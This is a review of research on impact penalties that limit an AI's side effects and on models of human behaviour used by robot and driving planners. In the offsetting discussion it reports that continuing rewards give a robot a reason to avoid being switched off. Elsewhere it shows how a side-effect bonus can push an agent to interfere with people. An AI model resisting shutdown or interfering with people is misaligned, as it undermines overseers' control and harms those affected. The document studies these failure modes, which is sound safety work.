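*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from one reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the AI to do something else in the same place. If a robot breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow.

The planner computes how quickly it could complete a hypothetical new task starting from the present state. The task is to reach a goal state, which the method picks at random from all possible states. If the planner would need N steps, it gets a bonus of γ^N for that task. It averages this bonus over the possible tasks, multiplies the average by a weight, and adds the result to its reward.

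On its own, the bonus encourages interference. In a world with only two states, "sandwich" and "no sandwich", somebody eats the sandwich if the robot does nothing, and it is gone for good. If the robot holds on to the sandwich, it can still do a future task that needs one, and it can get rid of the sandwich later if a task requires that. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the robot gets more reward by interfering in such a world unless future tasks are much more likely to need the sandwich gone than to need it there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, they would have to be at least 100 times as likely.

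To remove this incentive, they add a simulated reference agent, which follows the baseline policy from the beginning. The robot gets the bonus for a future task only when both it and the reference agent have reached the goal:

bonus for one task = expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

N is the number of steps that the robot would need to complete a task, and N′ is the number that the reference agent would need. In the reference agent's world, somebody has eaten the sandwich, so N′ is infinite for any task that requires the sandwich. The bonus for such a task is therefore 0, and the robot gains nothing by taking the sandwich from her. If nothing happens by chance, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

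The method relies heavily on forecasts of other people's behavior. The planner has to simulate what they would have done from the moment the robot started work. It also has to predict how they would help or hinder both the robot and the reference agent during the future task.

### Where the baseline starts

A planner can run the baseline policy from the start of the episode (one complete run of a task) or from the previous step. Starting from the previous step shows what would have happened if the robot had skipped its latest action. The planner has already seen everything people did before then, so it has to forecast only what comes next. If the baseline starts with the episode, the planner has to work out what everyone would have done since the robot began.

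The previous-step baseline therefore needs less forecasting, and Turner and colleagues say it is meant to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans. But it fails in a simple example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. A robot opens the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.

- With the previous-step baseline, a rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the robot opens the door, and the robot receives a penalty. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so a broken vase is the default outcome. The robot gets no further penalty for walking away, and it can't recover the penalty it has already received by closing the door.
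- With the baseline that starts with the episode, the comparison is always with a closed door and an intact vase. The robot can return to that state by closing the door behind it, so it has a reason to do so.

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Krakovna pointed out that burglars, as well as the wind, might come in through the open door. The penalty then depends on a forecast of what people will do. If the behaviour model assigns no chance to a burglary, neither baseline gives the robot a reason to shut the door to keep burglars out.

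Starting the baseline with the episode causes a different problem, known as offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the robot gets a reward for taking it off. In the baseline, the robot does nothing and the vase breaks. After collecting its reward, the robot can bring the world closer to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues preferred the previous-step baseline for this reason. By 2020, they had changed their minds, because closing the door is also offsetting, but desirable. They suggested keeping the baseline that starts with the episode and rewarding the robot for as long as the vase is intact.

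Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three problems with rewarding the finished state of a task to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to work might also encourage the robot to ignore other side effects of the finished task. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. A robot that continues to earn rewards after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

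| Baseline | What the planner has to forecast about people | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing, for the baseline itself | The robot may stop people from changing things |
| Doing nothing since the start | Everything they would have done since then | The robot may undo its own useful work |
| Doing nothing since the previous step | What they will do from now on | The robot has no reason to close the door |

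Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car using the previous-step baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash would have spilt it anyway.

Krakovna still considered the choice of baseline an open question in 2021. On AXRP, she said that if an AI acts continuously, a baseline that starts with the episode describes a world less and less like the real one. For a household robot, much of that difference would be things people might have done.

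### The sushi test

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in 2020 in a gridworld sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, one square for each action the AI takes, and a person eats it when it reaches the end. The AI's task is to reach a goal square. It can go directly, or take a longer route and push the sushi off the belt so the person can't eat it.

Each AI learned by trial and error over 50,000 episodes and sampled ten possible future tasks to estimate the bonus. Some calculated the value of each future task exactly, while others estimated it with a small neural network. Krakovna and colleagues counted how often each AI interfered in the last 1,000 episodes.

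| Version of the AI | Interference per episode, exact agents | Interference per episode, approximate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Future-task bonus without a baseline | 1 | 0.64 |
| Future-task bonus with a baseline | 0 | 0.05 |

An AI with no bonus never interfered, because it had no reason to care about the sushi. The bonus therefore caused the interference, and adding the baseline stopped it. In tests of ordinary side effects, such as breaking a vase, the results were the same with and without the baseline.

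The person in this test is very easy to forecast because he eats the sushi whenever it reaches him and does nothing else. The AI learned what happens when it does nothing by sometimes standing still, and this gave similar results to an exact model. If the person's behaviour had varied from day to day, the AI would have learned much less from the same experience about what he would have done on a particular day.

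Krakovna and colleagues also proved that the method never rewards interference, but only for deterministic settings, where nothing happens by chance. If the robot does nothing, it is always in the same state as the reference agent, so N equals N′ and the bonus is γ^N′. If it does anything else, max(N, N′) can't be smaller than N′, so the bonus can't be larger. Doing nothing is therefore the best policy when there is no other task. The first step of this proof fails in a world with chance events, because the robot and the reference agent can both do nothing and still end up in different states, since other people may act differently in the two runs.

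### A person whose behaviour varies

Suppose a person takes a cup from a table on half of all days, whatever the robot does. The planner simulates one run in which the robot does its chores and another in which it does nothing. If the planner makes a separate random draw in each run to decide whether she takes the cup, the two runs will differ half the time. In a quarter of cases she takes it only in the run with the chores, and in another quarter only in the idle run. The planner then penalizes the robot's actions for a difference they didn't cause.

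The planner can remove the false alarm in two simple ways. It can use the same random draw in both runs, so that she takes the cup in both or in neither. Or it can compare expected values. The cup has a 50% chance of still being there in each run, so the difference is zero.

Random draws also affect the future-task bonus. The formula of Krakovna and colleagues multiplies the probabilities for the robot and the reference agent, which is equivalent to making a separate draw for each. Suppose a future task needs the cup and there is no discounting. If the robot leaves her alone, the cup is there in both runs with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the bonus. If the robot stops her from taking the cup, it is certain to be there in the robot's run and has a 0.5 probability of being there in the reference agent's, so interfering doubles the bonus to 0.5.

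| What the robot does | How often the runs differ (separate draws) | How often the runs differ (shared draw) | Bonus (separate draws) | Bonus (shared draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Stops her from taking the cup | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smashes the cup | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

With separate draws, a penalty for any difference between the runs is the same whether the robot leaves the cup alone, guards it or smashes it, so it can't guide how the robot treats the cup. Relative reachability would do worse, because it counts only losses. The robot would be penalized in the 25% of cases where the cup is missing only from its own run, and it could avoid that penalty completely by stopping her. With a shared draw, all of these measures work as intended. The robot gains nothing by interfering and is still penalized for smashing the cup.

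Krakovna and colleagues recognised the problem in an appendix to the 2020 paper. In their example, a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot shouldn't interfere when she does, but it also shouldn't break the vase the other 90% of the time. They conclude that we should measure the robot's effects against what the person was going to do on that particular occasion, not against an average of everything she might have done.

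Comparing average outcomes can miss a robot's effects on individual days. Suppose the robot hides the cup whenever she comes to take it and smashes it whenever she doesn't. The robot changes the outcome every day, but the cup still survives on half of all days, just as it would have without the robot, so the averages show no difference.

To compare specific occasions, Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. A planner can use the same seed for two simulations of a person, but a real person has no seed, so when the robot has already affected what someone did, the planner has to infer what that person would have done otherwise. Krakovna repeated on AXRP that the definition of interference doesn't quite work when events involve chance, and said she had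 no satisfactory answer.

### A person who reacts to the robot

So far, the robot's presence has made no difference to whether she takes the cup. Suppose instead that she worries about the robot knocking it over, so she takes it away on 90% of days when the robot is around and on 50% of days when it isn't. The robot's presence then raises the probability by 0.4. A fixed behaviour model that predicts 50% in both cases misses this effect entirely. Using the same random draws in both runs doesn't help, because the simulated person then behaves identically in each.

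Even an accurate behaviour model can miss the effect if the baseline is wrong. Lindner and colleagues note that in the original proposal for this kind of baseline, by Armstrong and Levinstein in 2017, the baseline was a world in which nobody had ever deployed the AI. Later methods use a world in which the AI is present but idle. If an idle robot worries her as much as a busy one, she takes the cup away on 90% of days in both runs, and the penalty is zero. An AI that learns about the baseline by standing still, as in the sushi test, would miss the effect for the same reason.

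### When every action changes what people do

Very small changes can have large effects in a household. If a robot makes someone wait a few seconds at a door, she may miss a neighbour on the stairs and spend the morning differently. Lindner and colleagues discuss this problem for chaotic environments in general, where small disturbances can grow into large differences. Almost any action the AI takes will then lead to a state very different from the baseline and receive a large penalty. If the weight on the penalty is high, the AI does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight until the AI starts to work, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, since it doesn't distinguish damage from harmless changes.

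More accurate forecasts can make this worse. An AI with a crude behaviour model wouldn't realise that delaying someone at the door could affect the rest of their morning, but one that could trace those consequences in detail would find an impact in everything it did. Lindner and colleagues conclude that an AI with very accurate forecasts needs a more intelligent penalty. They don't recommend limiting the AI's ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

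The planner could describe the world more coarsely by leaving out irrelevant detail, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommended. For example, it could record whether the neighbour is at home but not where she is standing. Lindner and colleagues reply that small causes can have large effects that still show up in a coarse description. They add that an advanced AI might change how it represents the world, and the designer would then no longer control the level of detail.

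Lindner and colleagues see more promise in another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, comparing probabilities instead of single trajectories. The planner would calculate the probability of each state given the actions the AI took, and again given the actions in the baseline. Both calculations would average over all the disturbances that the AI didn't cause. A delay at the door might change what the neighbour does on a particular morning without changing the probability that her vase is intact in the evening. If so, the delay would have no measured effect on the vase. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that implemented this idea.

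In the cup example, comparing probabilities removes the false alarm, just as comparing expected values does. It would also detect the robot that alternately hides and smashes the cup, if the planner calculates the probabilities separately for each action. Once the robot has smashed the cup, the probability that the cup is intact is 0, compared with 0.5 in the baseline. But the probabilities come from a behaviour model. If that model predicts she will take the cup on 50% of days whether or not the robot is there, the comparison will miss the increase to 90%.

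In the rollouts used by Turner and colleagues, the simulated AI takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an AI could simulate a jump this way but not the landing. Similarly, if a robot has to go through a doorway, the simulated robot steps into it and stops, so the simulated person can't get past and has to go another way. The penalty then includes an obstruction that the robot never planned to cause. Lindner and colleagues suggest trying other rollout policies, such as the one the AI is actually following. The behaviour model would then have to predict how people respond to a moving robot.

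### Hidden facts, long simulations and destructive agents

Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that none of the three penalties is ready for real-world use. They ran no experiments and based their argument on how the methods are defined.

Schimpf and Fluri first object that relative reachability and the future-task method assume full observability. To average over the reachability of every state, for example, a planner has to know which state it is in. They consider this very difficult, and perhaps impossible, in complex settings with other intelligent agents. A planner might instead calculate the penalty for each state it thinks possible and weight the results by how likely it thinks each state is. But errors in those probabilities could then make the penalty wrong. In the letterbox example, the planner was almost certain that the person was heading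 for the wrong door, and it would have calculated the baseline from that belief.

They object to rollouts because uncertainty accumulates over time, which they say makes long rollouts impossible to compute properly. This problem affects the future-task method most, because that method simulates the baseline from the beginning. The objection seems too strong for short rollouts. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, simulating a few seconds is enough to predict that the vase will break. Predicting what a family would have done all day without the robot is much harder, though how quickly such forecasts get worse depends on the setting.

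Schimpf and Fluri object that the future-task method can fail to penalize side effects when the baseline includes a destructive second agent. Suppose an AI's baseline policy is to do nothing, and that if it did nothing, somebody would build a second AI that would destroy almost everything. In the simulated baseline, the reference agent can then no longer reach any worthwhile goal. The first AI gets a bonus only for goals that the reference agent also reaches, so its bonus falls to zero whatever it does. It can then pursue its original reward with no penalty for side effects, even if it has already prevented anyone from building the second AI in the real world.

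The argument follows from the formula, because the bonus is always 0 if N′ is infinite for every task. But the bonus disappears only if every future task becomes impossible in the baseline. If the second AI left a tenth of those tasks possible, the first AI would still have a reason to keep them possible. Relative reachability has the same weakness when its baseline starts with the episode, since it doesn't penalize a robot for losing options that the baseline doesn't have. A previous-step baseline is less prone to this problem because it starts from the real world, in which the second AI doesn't exist.

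The predicted destruction doesn't need to be real or deliberate. Suppose a household robot wrongly predicts that decorators will empty the living room this afternoon and throw everything away. In its baseline, future tasks involving the room's contents are impossible, so the robot can break anything in there without losing any of its bonus. The method was designed to ignore losses that the AI doesn't cause, but the wrong prediction makes it ignore damage that wouldn't have happened without the robot.

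Schimpf and Fluri concede that attainable utility preservation should work wherever the AI can learn a value function, which doesn't require full observability. Turner and colleagues define the method for fully observable settings. Their gridworld results give the broader claim some support, since the version without a model passed both tests that included a person, but those tests were fully observable. For partially observable settings, they only speculate that a few auxiliary rewards related to the task would make the AI cautious.

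In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the value functions in the penalty with scores from a group of overseers and adjust the penalty's weight in response to observed losses.

Learning a value function doesn't remove the need for forecasts altogether. The version without a model failed the shutdown test because it couldn't look ahead to a delayed effect. Rollouts correct that failure, but they need a model of what other people will do. The AI also has to learn its auxiliary values before the penalty can work. Schimpf and Fluri point out that the AI may cause side effects if it learns these values in the real world. Values learned in a training environment may be wrong for the people it meets later.

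## The case that simple models are good enough

Most planners need much less forecasting than an impact penalty, which can require predicting what a whole family would have done all day. A robot crossing a room, for example, has to know roughly where people will be for the next few seconds, and roboticists who use simple behaviour models argue that people are predictable enough for that.

Much of what people do is routine. Someone at a crossing waits for the green light and then goes. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that a "crosswalk script" is enough to predict this person's next step, even if we don't know their destination or beliefs. They cite cognitive science research suggesting that people often see each other as following scripts rather than pursuing deeply held goals.

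Frequent re-planning also limits the damage from a bad forecast. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second turns left. A straight-line forecast made just before the turn is wrong by 9.5 metres after 4.8 seconds. But if the robot observes her every 0.4 seconds, she is only about 0.8 metres from where it expected her when it notices the turn. Its next forecast then uses her new direction. This is good enough if the robot can stop or swerve in the remaining space.

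Simple models also have practical advantages. A model with few parameters has little room to overfit, or learn accidental features of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Engineers can also inspect a simple model and work out where it will fail. For example, the constant velocity formula doesn't account for walls, so they can tell that it will forecast people walking through them.

### Pedestrians over five seconds

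In 2019, the constant velocity model beat the best neural networks at forecasting pedestrians' movements. Schöller and colleagues compared them on video recordings of 1,950 people in five places, including university campuses and pedestrian zones. They trained each network on four of the places and tested it on the fifth, where it forecast 4.8 seconds of a person's movement from the previous 3.2 seconds.

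| Model | Average error | Error at the end of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED (a leading network at the time) | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (another leading network) | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.74 m | 1.48 m |
| Basic recurrent network | 0.99 m | 2.08 m |

Two other networks made 20 guesses per person, and only the best guess counted. For this comparison, Schöller and colleagues added random changes of direction to the constant velocity model. Its average error was then 0.28 metres, against 0.32 and 0.54 for the networks. This lead was less consistent, because the better network, Social GAN, had the lower error in three of the five places.

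Much of the small network's error came from overfitting to the places in its training data. In the recording made outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other four recordings. The network had learned the usual direction, and its average error at the hotel was 1.59 metres. Schöller and colleagues retrained it on relative movements instead of absolute positions and rotated the training paths at random. Its error at the hotel fell to 0.30 metres. Its average error across all five places fell to 0.42 metres, which was still no better than a constant-velocity model. The network was tiny by today's standards, with about 3,600 parameters, but larger versions overfitted more.

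Extra information didn't help much either. A network given only the last movement did as well as one given the full 3.2 seconds. Schöller and colleagues even gave the small network the true future positions of each person's 12 nearest neighbours, which a real planner wouldn't have. Its average error was 0.44 metres with this information and 0.42 without it. Either neighbours rarely change where someone walks or the networks couldn't learn how they do, and the experiment doesn't show which.

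These are averages over ordinary walking, most of which is nearly straight. They are weak evidence of how well a model predicts the rare moments when someone swerves, which matter most for a nearby robot's planning. A lower average error also doesn't guarantee a better plan.

A constant-velocity model does much worse at forecasting where a walk will end than a model that learns common routes and the points where people switch between them. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), the learned model's forecast included the correct end point 95% of the time, against 39% for constant velocity. The measure may favour the learned model, which can spread its forecast over several end points.

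Designers still use the constant-velocity model for short-range planning. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a robot's planner assumes that people on straight paths will keep the same velocity, and it uses a similar formula for people walking in circles.

### The 2023 driving result

A low forecast error is useful to a planner only if it leads to better decisions, so driving benchmarks are a more direct test. nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner controls one car for 15 seconds at a time, with a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything around it. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that makes a car approach a target speed while keeping its distance from the car in front. Scores run from 0 to 100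 and combine safety, progress and comfort. Causing a collision usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It works in five steps:

1. It finds a route on the map and takes the centre of the lane as its path.
2. It forecasts every other moving road user at constant velocity for eight seconds.
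3. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.
5. If it expects even that one to cause a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

On 1,118 scenarios with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92, IDM alone scored 77, and the best learned planner scored 72. An extended version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Its learned component adjusted only the part of the trajectory beyond two seconds, which nuPlan's controller doesn't use, so it improved the match with human drivers' long-range paths without changing how the car drove.

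This was strong evidence for rule-based planning, but weaker evidence for simple behaviour models. When Dauner and colleagues removed the constant velocity forecasts, the planner's score fell from 92 to 86, which was still higher than the learned planners' scores. Most of those learned planners imitated the recorded driver, so the experiment didn't compare constant velocity with a richer forecast of other people. PDM-Closed also chose its trajectories using a scoring function that closely resembled nuPlan's own.

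Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that their planner never changes lanes. They also describe the reactive traffic as unrealistically passive and the replayed traffic as too aggressive, because replayed cars ignore the planner's car.

### Driving benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since partly caught up, and planners that combine learning with rules now usually score highest. The table shows scores with reactive traffic on the same 1,118 scenarios (Val14) and on a harder set (Test14-hard). *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports its own score, and the others come from Look (2026), *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*.

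| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, plus rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 90.6 | Not reported |
| Look's best textbook planner on nuPlan | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| GRID-Planner | Learned | 82.6 | 71.2 |

PDM-Closed still scores near the top on the ordinary scenarios, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that many leading learned planners struggle to match its reliability. *MDG* (2025) finds that planners with built-in rules or knowledge of the scoring score slightly higher than its own learned planner. Researchers built Test14-hard from scenarios where PDM-Closed performs poorly, so its lower score there is partly due to how the scenarios were chosen. Look's textbook planner also assumes constant velocity and scores higher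 on that set, which suggests that PDM-Closed's forecasts are not its main weakness.

Small gaps in these tables mean little, because the same planner can score differently in different papers. *G2DP* (2026) reports 83.3 on Val14 with reactive traffic for Flow Planner, another learned planner, while *GRID-Planner* got 79.9 when running it locally.

Planners that learn from data still struggle with unpredictable people. In a separate test, *G2DP* reports that Diffusion Planner scores 52.9 overall but only 26.2 in scenarios with jaywalkers. Flow Planner scores 61.8 overall and 43.6 in the jaywalker scenarios.

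The simulated traffic may make simple forecasts look better than they are, because an IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead of it. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars near the planner with cars controlled by a neural network trained on real traffic. PDM-Closed's score fell only from 91.6 to 90.6 on ordinary scenarios, but it fell from 75.2 to 67.3 on hard ones. They conclude that the older traffic concealed the advantages of learned planners in complex interactions.

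However, part of the fall may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some of nuPlan's measures reward a planner for staying close to what the recorded human did. As other cars react more, the human's path becomes harder to follow, and a planner can lose points for leaving it even if it drives well.

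Look also tested planners without perfect perception, using HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. He took UniAD, a learned driving system that plans a path from images, and replaced only its final planning stage with each of sixteen textbook planners. Nine did better than UniAD's own planner. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, although a newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios.

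The improvement depended on what the other cars were doing. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. The improvement was similar with oncoming cars, but there was none with cars that deliberately steered towards the planner's car. The textbook planners used UniAD's learned forecasts in this test, so the result supports simple planning more than simple forecasting.

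### Routines as short programs

Jha and colleagues use short computer programs to represent routines that straight lines can't describe, such as "collect the toys and put them on the chairs". Their method, ROTE, uses three steps to predict someone's next action from their observed actions.

First, a language model reads a record of what the person saw and did, then writes candidate Python programs (30 in the main experiments). Each program takes the current situation and returns an action. The model is told to write short, efficient programs, on the principle that a shorter explanation of the same behaviour is more likely to hold in new situations.

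ROTE then weights the programs by Bayesian inference:

weight of program ∝ prior × product of P(observed action | program)

The prior is the probability the language model gave the program's text when writing it. People don't follow programs exactly, so ROTE assigns probability 1 − ε to the action the program predicts and divides ε equally among the others. With ε = 0.1 and six possible actions, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs start with equal priors and one makes one more mistake than the other, it ends up with 1/45 of the other's weight. ROTE also discards programs that fit very badly and has the language model write replacements.

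Finally, ROTE takes a weighted vote of the programs' predictions. Suppose "patrol clockwise" has 40% of the weight and predicts a step to the right, while two other programs with 35% and 25% both predict a step up. ROTE predicts a step up, which has 60% of the weight, even though "patrol clockwise" is the most probable single program.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three alternatives: behaviour cloning, AutoToM, and simply asking a language model for the next action. AutoToM is a form of inverse planning, which works backwards from actions to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. The researchers tested the methods in *Construction*, a gridworld with coloured blocks, and *Partnr*, a simulated household. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three small language models.

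| Whose behaviour | ROTE | Asking a language model | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in *Construction*, several actions ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in *Construction*, several actions ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents in *Partnr*, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Jha and colleagues report the results for behaviour cloning mainly in charts. ROTE beat behaviour cloning by a statistically significant margin in all of these comparisons, and they report that it outperformed the alternatives by up to 50%.

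ROTE predicted people's actions more accurately than the two alternatives in the table, but it was still wrong two times out of three. The alternatives did about as well as guessing at random among the six actions. The comparison may also be unfair to inverse planning. AutoToM, the inverse planning method, scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which is worse than random guessing, so it probably failed to produce usable answers.

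In the human study, ten people acted out ten behaviours in *Construction*, such as patrolling or moving blocks. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the person's next five actions. ROTE predicted about as well as these viewers, although they had seen three example recordings beforehand and ROTE had not. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive behaviours, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down, while the viewers were better at predicting goal-directed ones, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

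The study shows that programs can capture some human routines, but the test was well suited to programs. Jha and colleagues had written the ten behaviours by hand as programs, and the participants acted out their own interpretations of those behaviours. Each person was also alone in the gridworld, so nobody had to react to anyone else. A person cooking dinner while a robot moves around the kitchen may be much harder to describe in a few lines of code.

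*Partnr* is a better test in one respect, because its agents were language models doing household tasks and had no hand-written program for ROTE to find. ROTE kept its lead there. Forcing the programs into a fixed set of states had worked for the scripted agents, but here it cut accuracy from 54% to 44% with the language model that gave the best results. Even 44% was higher than the two alternatives in the table. In *Partnr*, ROTE predicted only which tool an agent would use, such as "pick" or "explore".

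Programs have the practical advantages that defenders of simple models want. ROTE can reuse them in a new room without querying the language model again, and in tests with scripted agents they transferred better than the alternatives. They also run quickly. ROTE is slower than behaviour cloning for a single prediction because it has to write the programs first, but it scales much better when a planner needs many steps.

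Engineers can also read the programs. Jha and colleagues print one that makes an agent pick up any block it is standing on if its hands are empty, and otherwise move in a random direction. Anyone reading it can see that it won't help a robot predict which way the agent will go. That would be much harder to find out from a neural network's weights. Still, the complete system is only partly simple, since a language model with billions of parameters supplies the candidate programs.

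### Forecasting totals instead of individuals

Some planning only requires predicting what a group will do in total. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 30% chance of running a washing machine this evening, and a power company wants to know how many will. If the households decide independently, the company can expect 3,000, with a standard deviation of only 46, or about 1.5% of the total. Errors about individuals mostly cancel out, so a model with one parameter can be accurate enough to plan by. Modelling each family's laundry habits would take a lot of work and add little.

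Simple models work when the planner's score depends on the total behavior of many people. Shop stock, traffic flow and electricity demand are therefore good candidates for coarse forecasts based on averages. Most of what a household robot does is a poor candidate, because a robot that is about to bump into someone needs information about that person.

But small disturbances don't always cancel out. If a price cut raises every household's chance from 30% to 33%, the expected total rises by 300, more than six times the original standard deviation. A planner that sets the price therefore needs a model of how customers respond to it, though that model can still be coarse.

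A change in one person can also spread. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in which each person joins in only after enough others have. Suppose 100 shoppers might stockpile flour. The first does so whatever happens, the second after seeing one other person stockpile, the third after seeing two, and so on, until all 100 have done it. If the second shopper instead waits to see two people, only the first stockpiles. The average number of people a shopper needs to see has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number who stockpile has fallen from 100 to 1.

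Lindner and colleagues raised the same problem for impact penalties that describe the world coarsely. This objection doesn't defeat the argument in general, because many totals are stable, and a company can check this against years of records. But the records show only how the total behaved under past conditions, so they are less useful if the planner is about to do something new that many people will notice.

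### Conditions for relying on a simple model

Simple models of individuals have had their best results over short horizons. The pedestrian forecasts ran for 4.8 seconds, and nuPlan's controller used only two seconds of each plan. Assuming constant velocity was much less useful for predicting where a whole walk would end.

The planners also updated their plans often. In nuPlan, a mistaken forecast of another car affects the plan only until the next observation, so a planner can drive well with forecasts that would be absurd to follow for a minute.

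The third condition is that other people don't react strategically to the planner. The pedestrians in the recordings that Schöller and colleagues used weren't responding to any of the models that forecast them, and the people in ROTE's gridworld were alone. When other road users reacted more realistically, PDM-Closed did worse in hard scenarios, and Look's best planner gained nothing against cars that steered towards it. Simple forecasts could also become less accurate if people learned to exploit a predictable robot, for instance by stepping in front of it because it always stops.

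A robot carrying a box past someone in a living room usually meets all three conditions. An impact penalty usually fails the first two if it compares outcomes with what would have happened had the planner done nothing since the episode began. Its forecasts may cover hours, and the planner can't correct them by observation because it never sees the world in which it did nothing.

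## The case for richer learned models of people and agents

A robot passing someone in a corridor only has to forecast where they will be, but a robot cooking with them also has to forecast which job they will do next, how well they will do it and which way round the table they will go. Researchers who favour richer behaviour models argue that simple ones get these things wrong systematically. People repeat the same mistakes, so a simple model's errors don't cancel out over many rollouts. People also follow conventions that the task doesn't determine, such as keeping left, and these differ from person to person. These researchers think designers should learn assumptions about people from larger amounts of behaviour instead of writing them by hand.

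### Learning from human players in *Overcooked*

Much of the evidence comes from *Overcooked*. In the version that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

At the time, several famous game-playing AIs had learned through self-play, meaning they played against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes can't leave the AI with less than it planned for, but that a partner's mistakes can. In their competitive example, an AI expects perfect play from its opponent and chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, then gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the AI expects perfect play from its partner and chooses a move that should earn them 8 points,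 but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three kinds of AI player. The first had learned by self-play, the second had trained in a group of three AIs that played with each other, and the third had trained with the cloned human model. Each person played in five kitchens. The AI trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage across all five was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the group-trained AI).

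Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from these results, including many in which people mainly watched the AI or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Many of the observed failures happened because the AI and the person followed different conventions. One kitchen is a ring, where the players can both go clockwise or both anticlockwise. The self-play AIs usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the AIs used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the other.

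Carroll and colleagues thought that better human models would help further, since their own model was very poor in two of the kitchens and the AI trained with it did less well there. But a cloned player also behaves more erratically than a self-play AI, so training with one might help simply by teaching an AI to cope with unfamiliar situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

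### Varied partners without human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that an AI can learn to play well with people without any recordings of them. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 AIs separately by self-play. These AIs start from different random settings, so they can settle on different conventions. The researchers keep three versions of each (untrained, half-trained and fully trained) to imitate partners with different levels of skill, then train a new AI to play with all 96.

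In a study with 114 people, this AI delivered significantly more soups than one trained with a cloned human model (p < 0.001). People also preferred it as a partner, though by a small margin (p = 0.047).

Including the less skilled versions made a large difference. Strouse and colleagues compared the average number of soups delivered per game with and without them, using simulated partners:

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three versions | Trained with fully trained versions only |
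|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play AIs of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained AIs | 8.6 | 1.0 |

This is evidence for the alternative explanation that Carroll and colleagues considered. However, the comparison wasn't very favourable to human data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues did, and used half of that data for the model that the rival AI trained with. The result shows that varied artificial partners can be better than a small amount of human data, but more human data might have changed the outcome.

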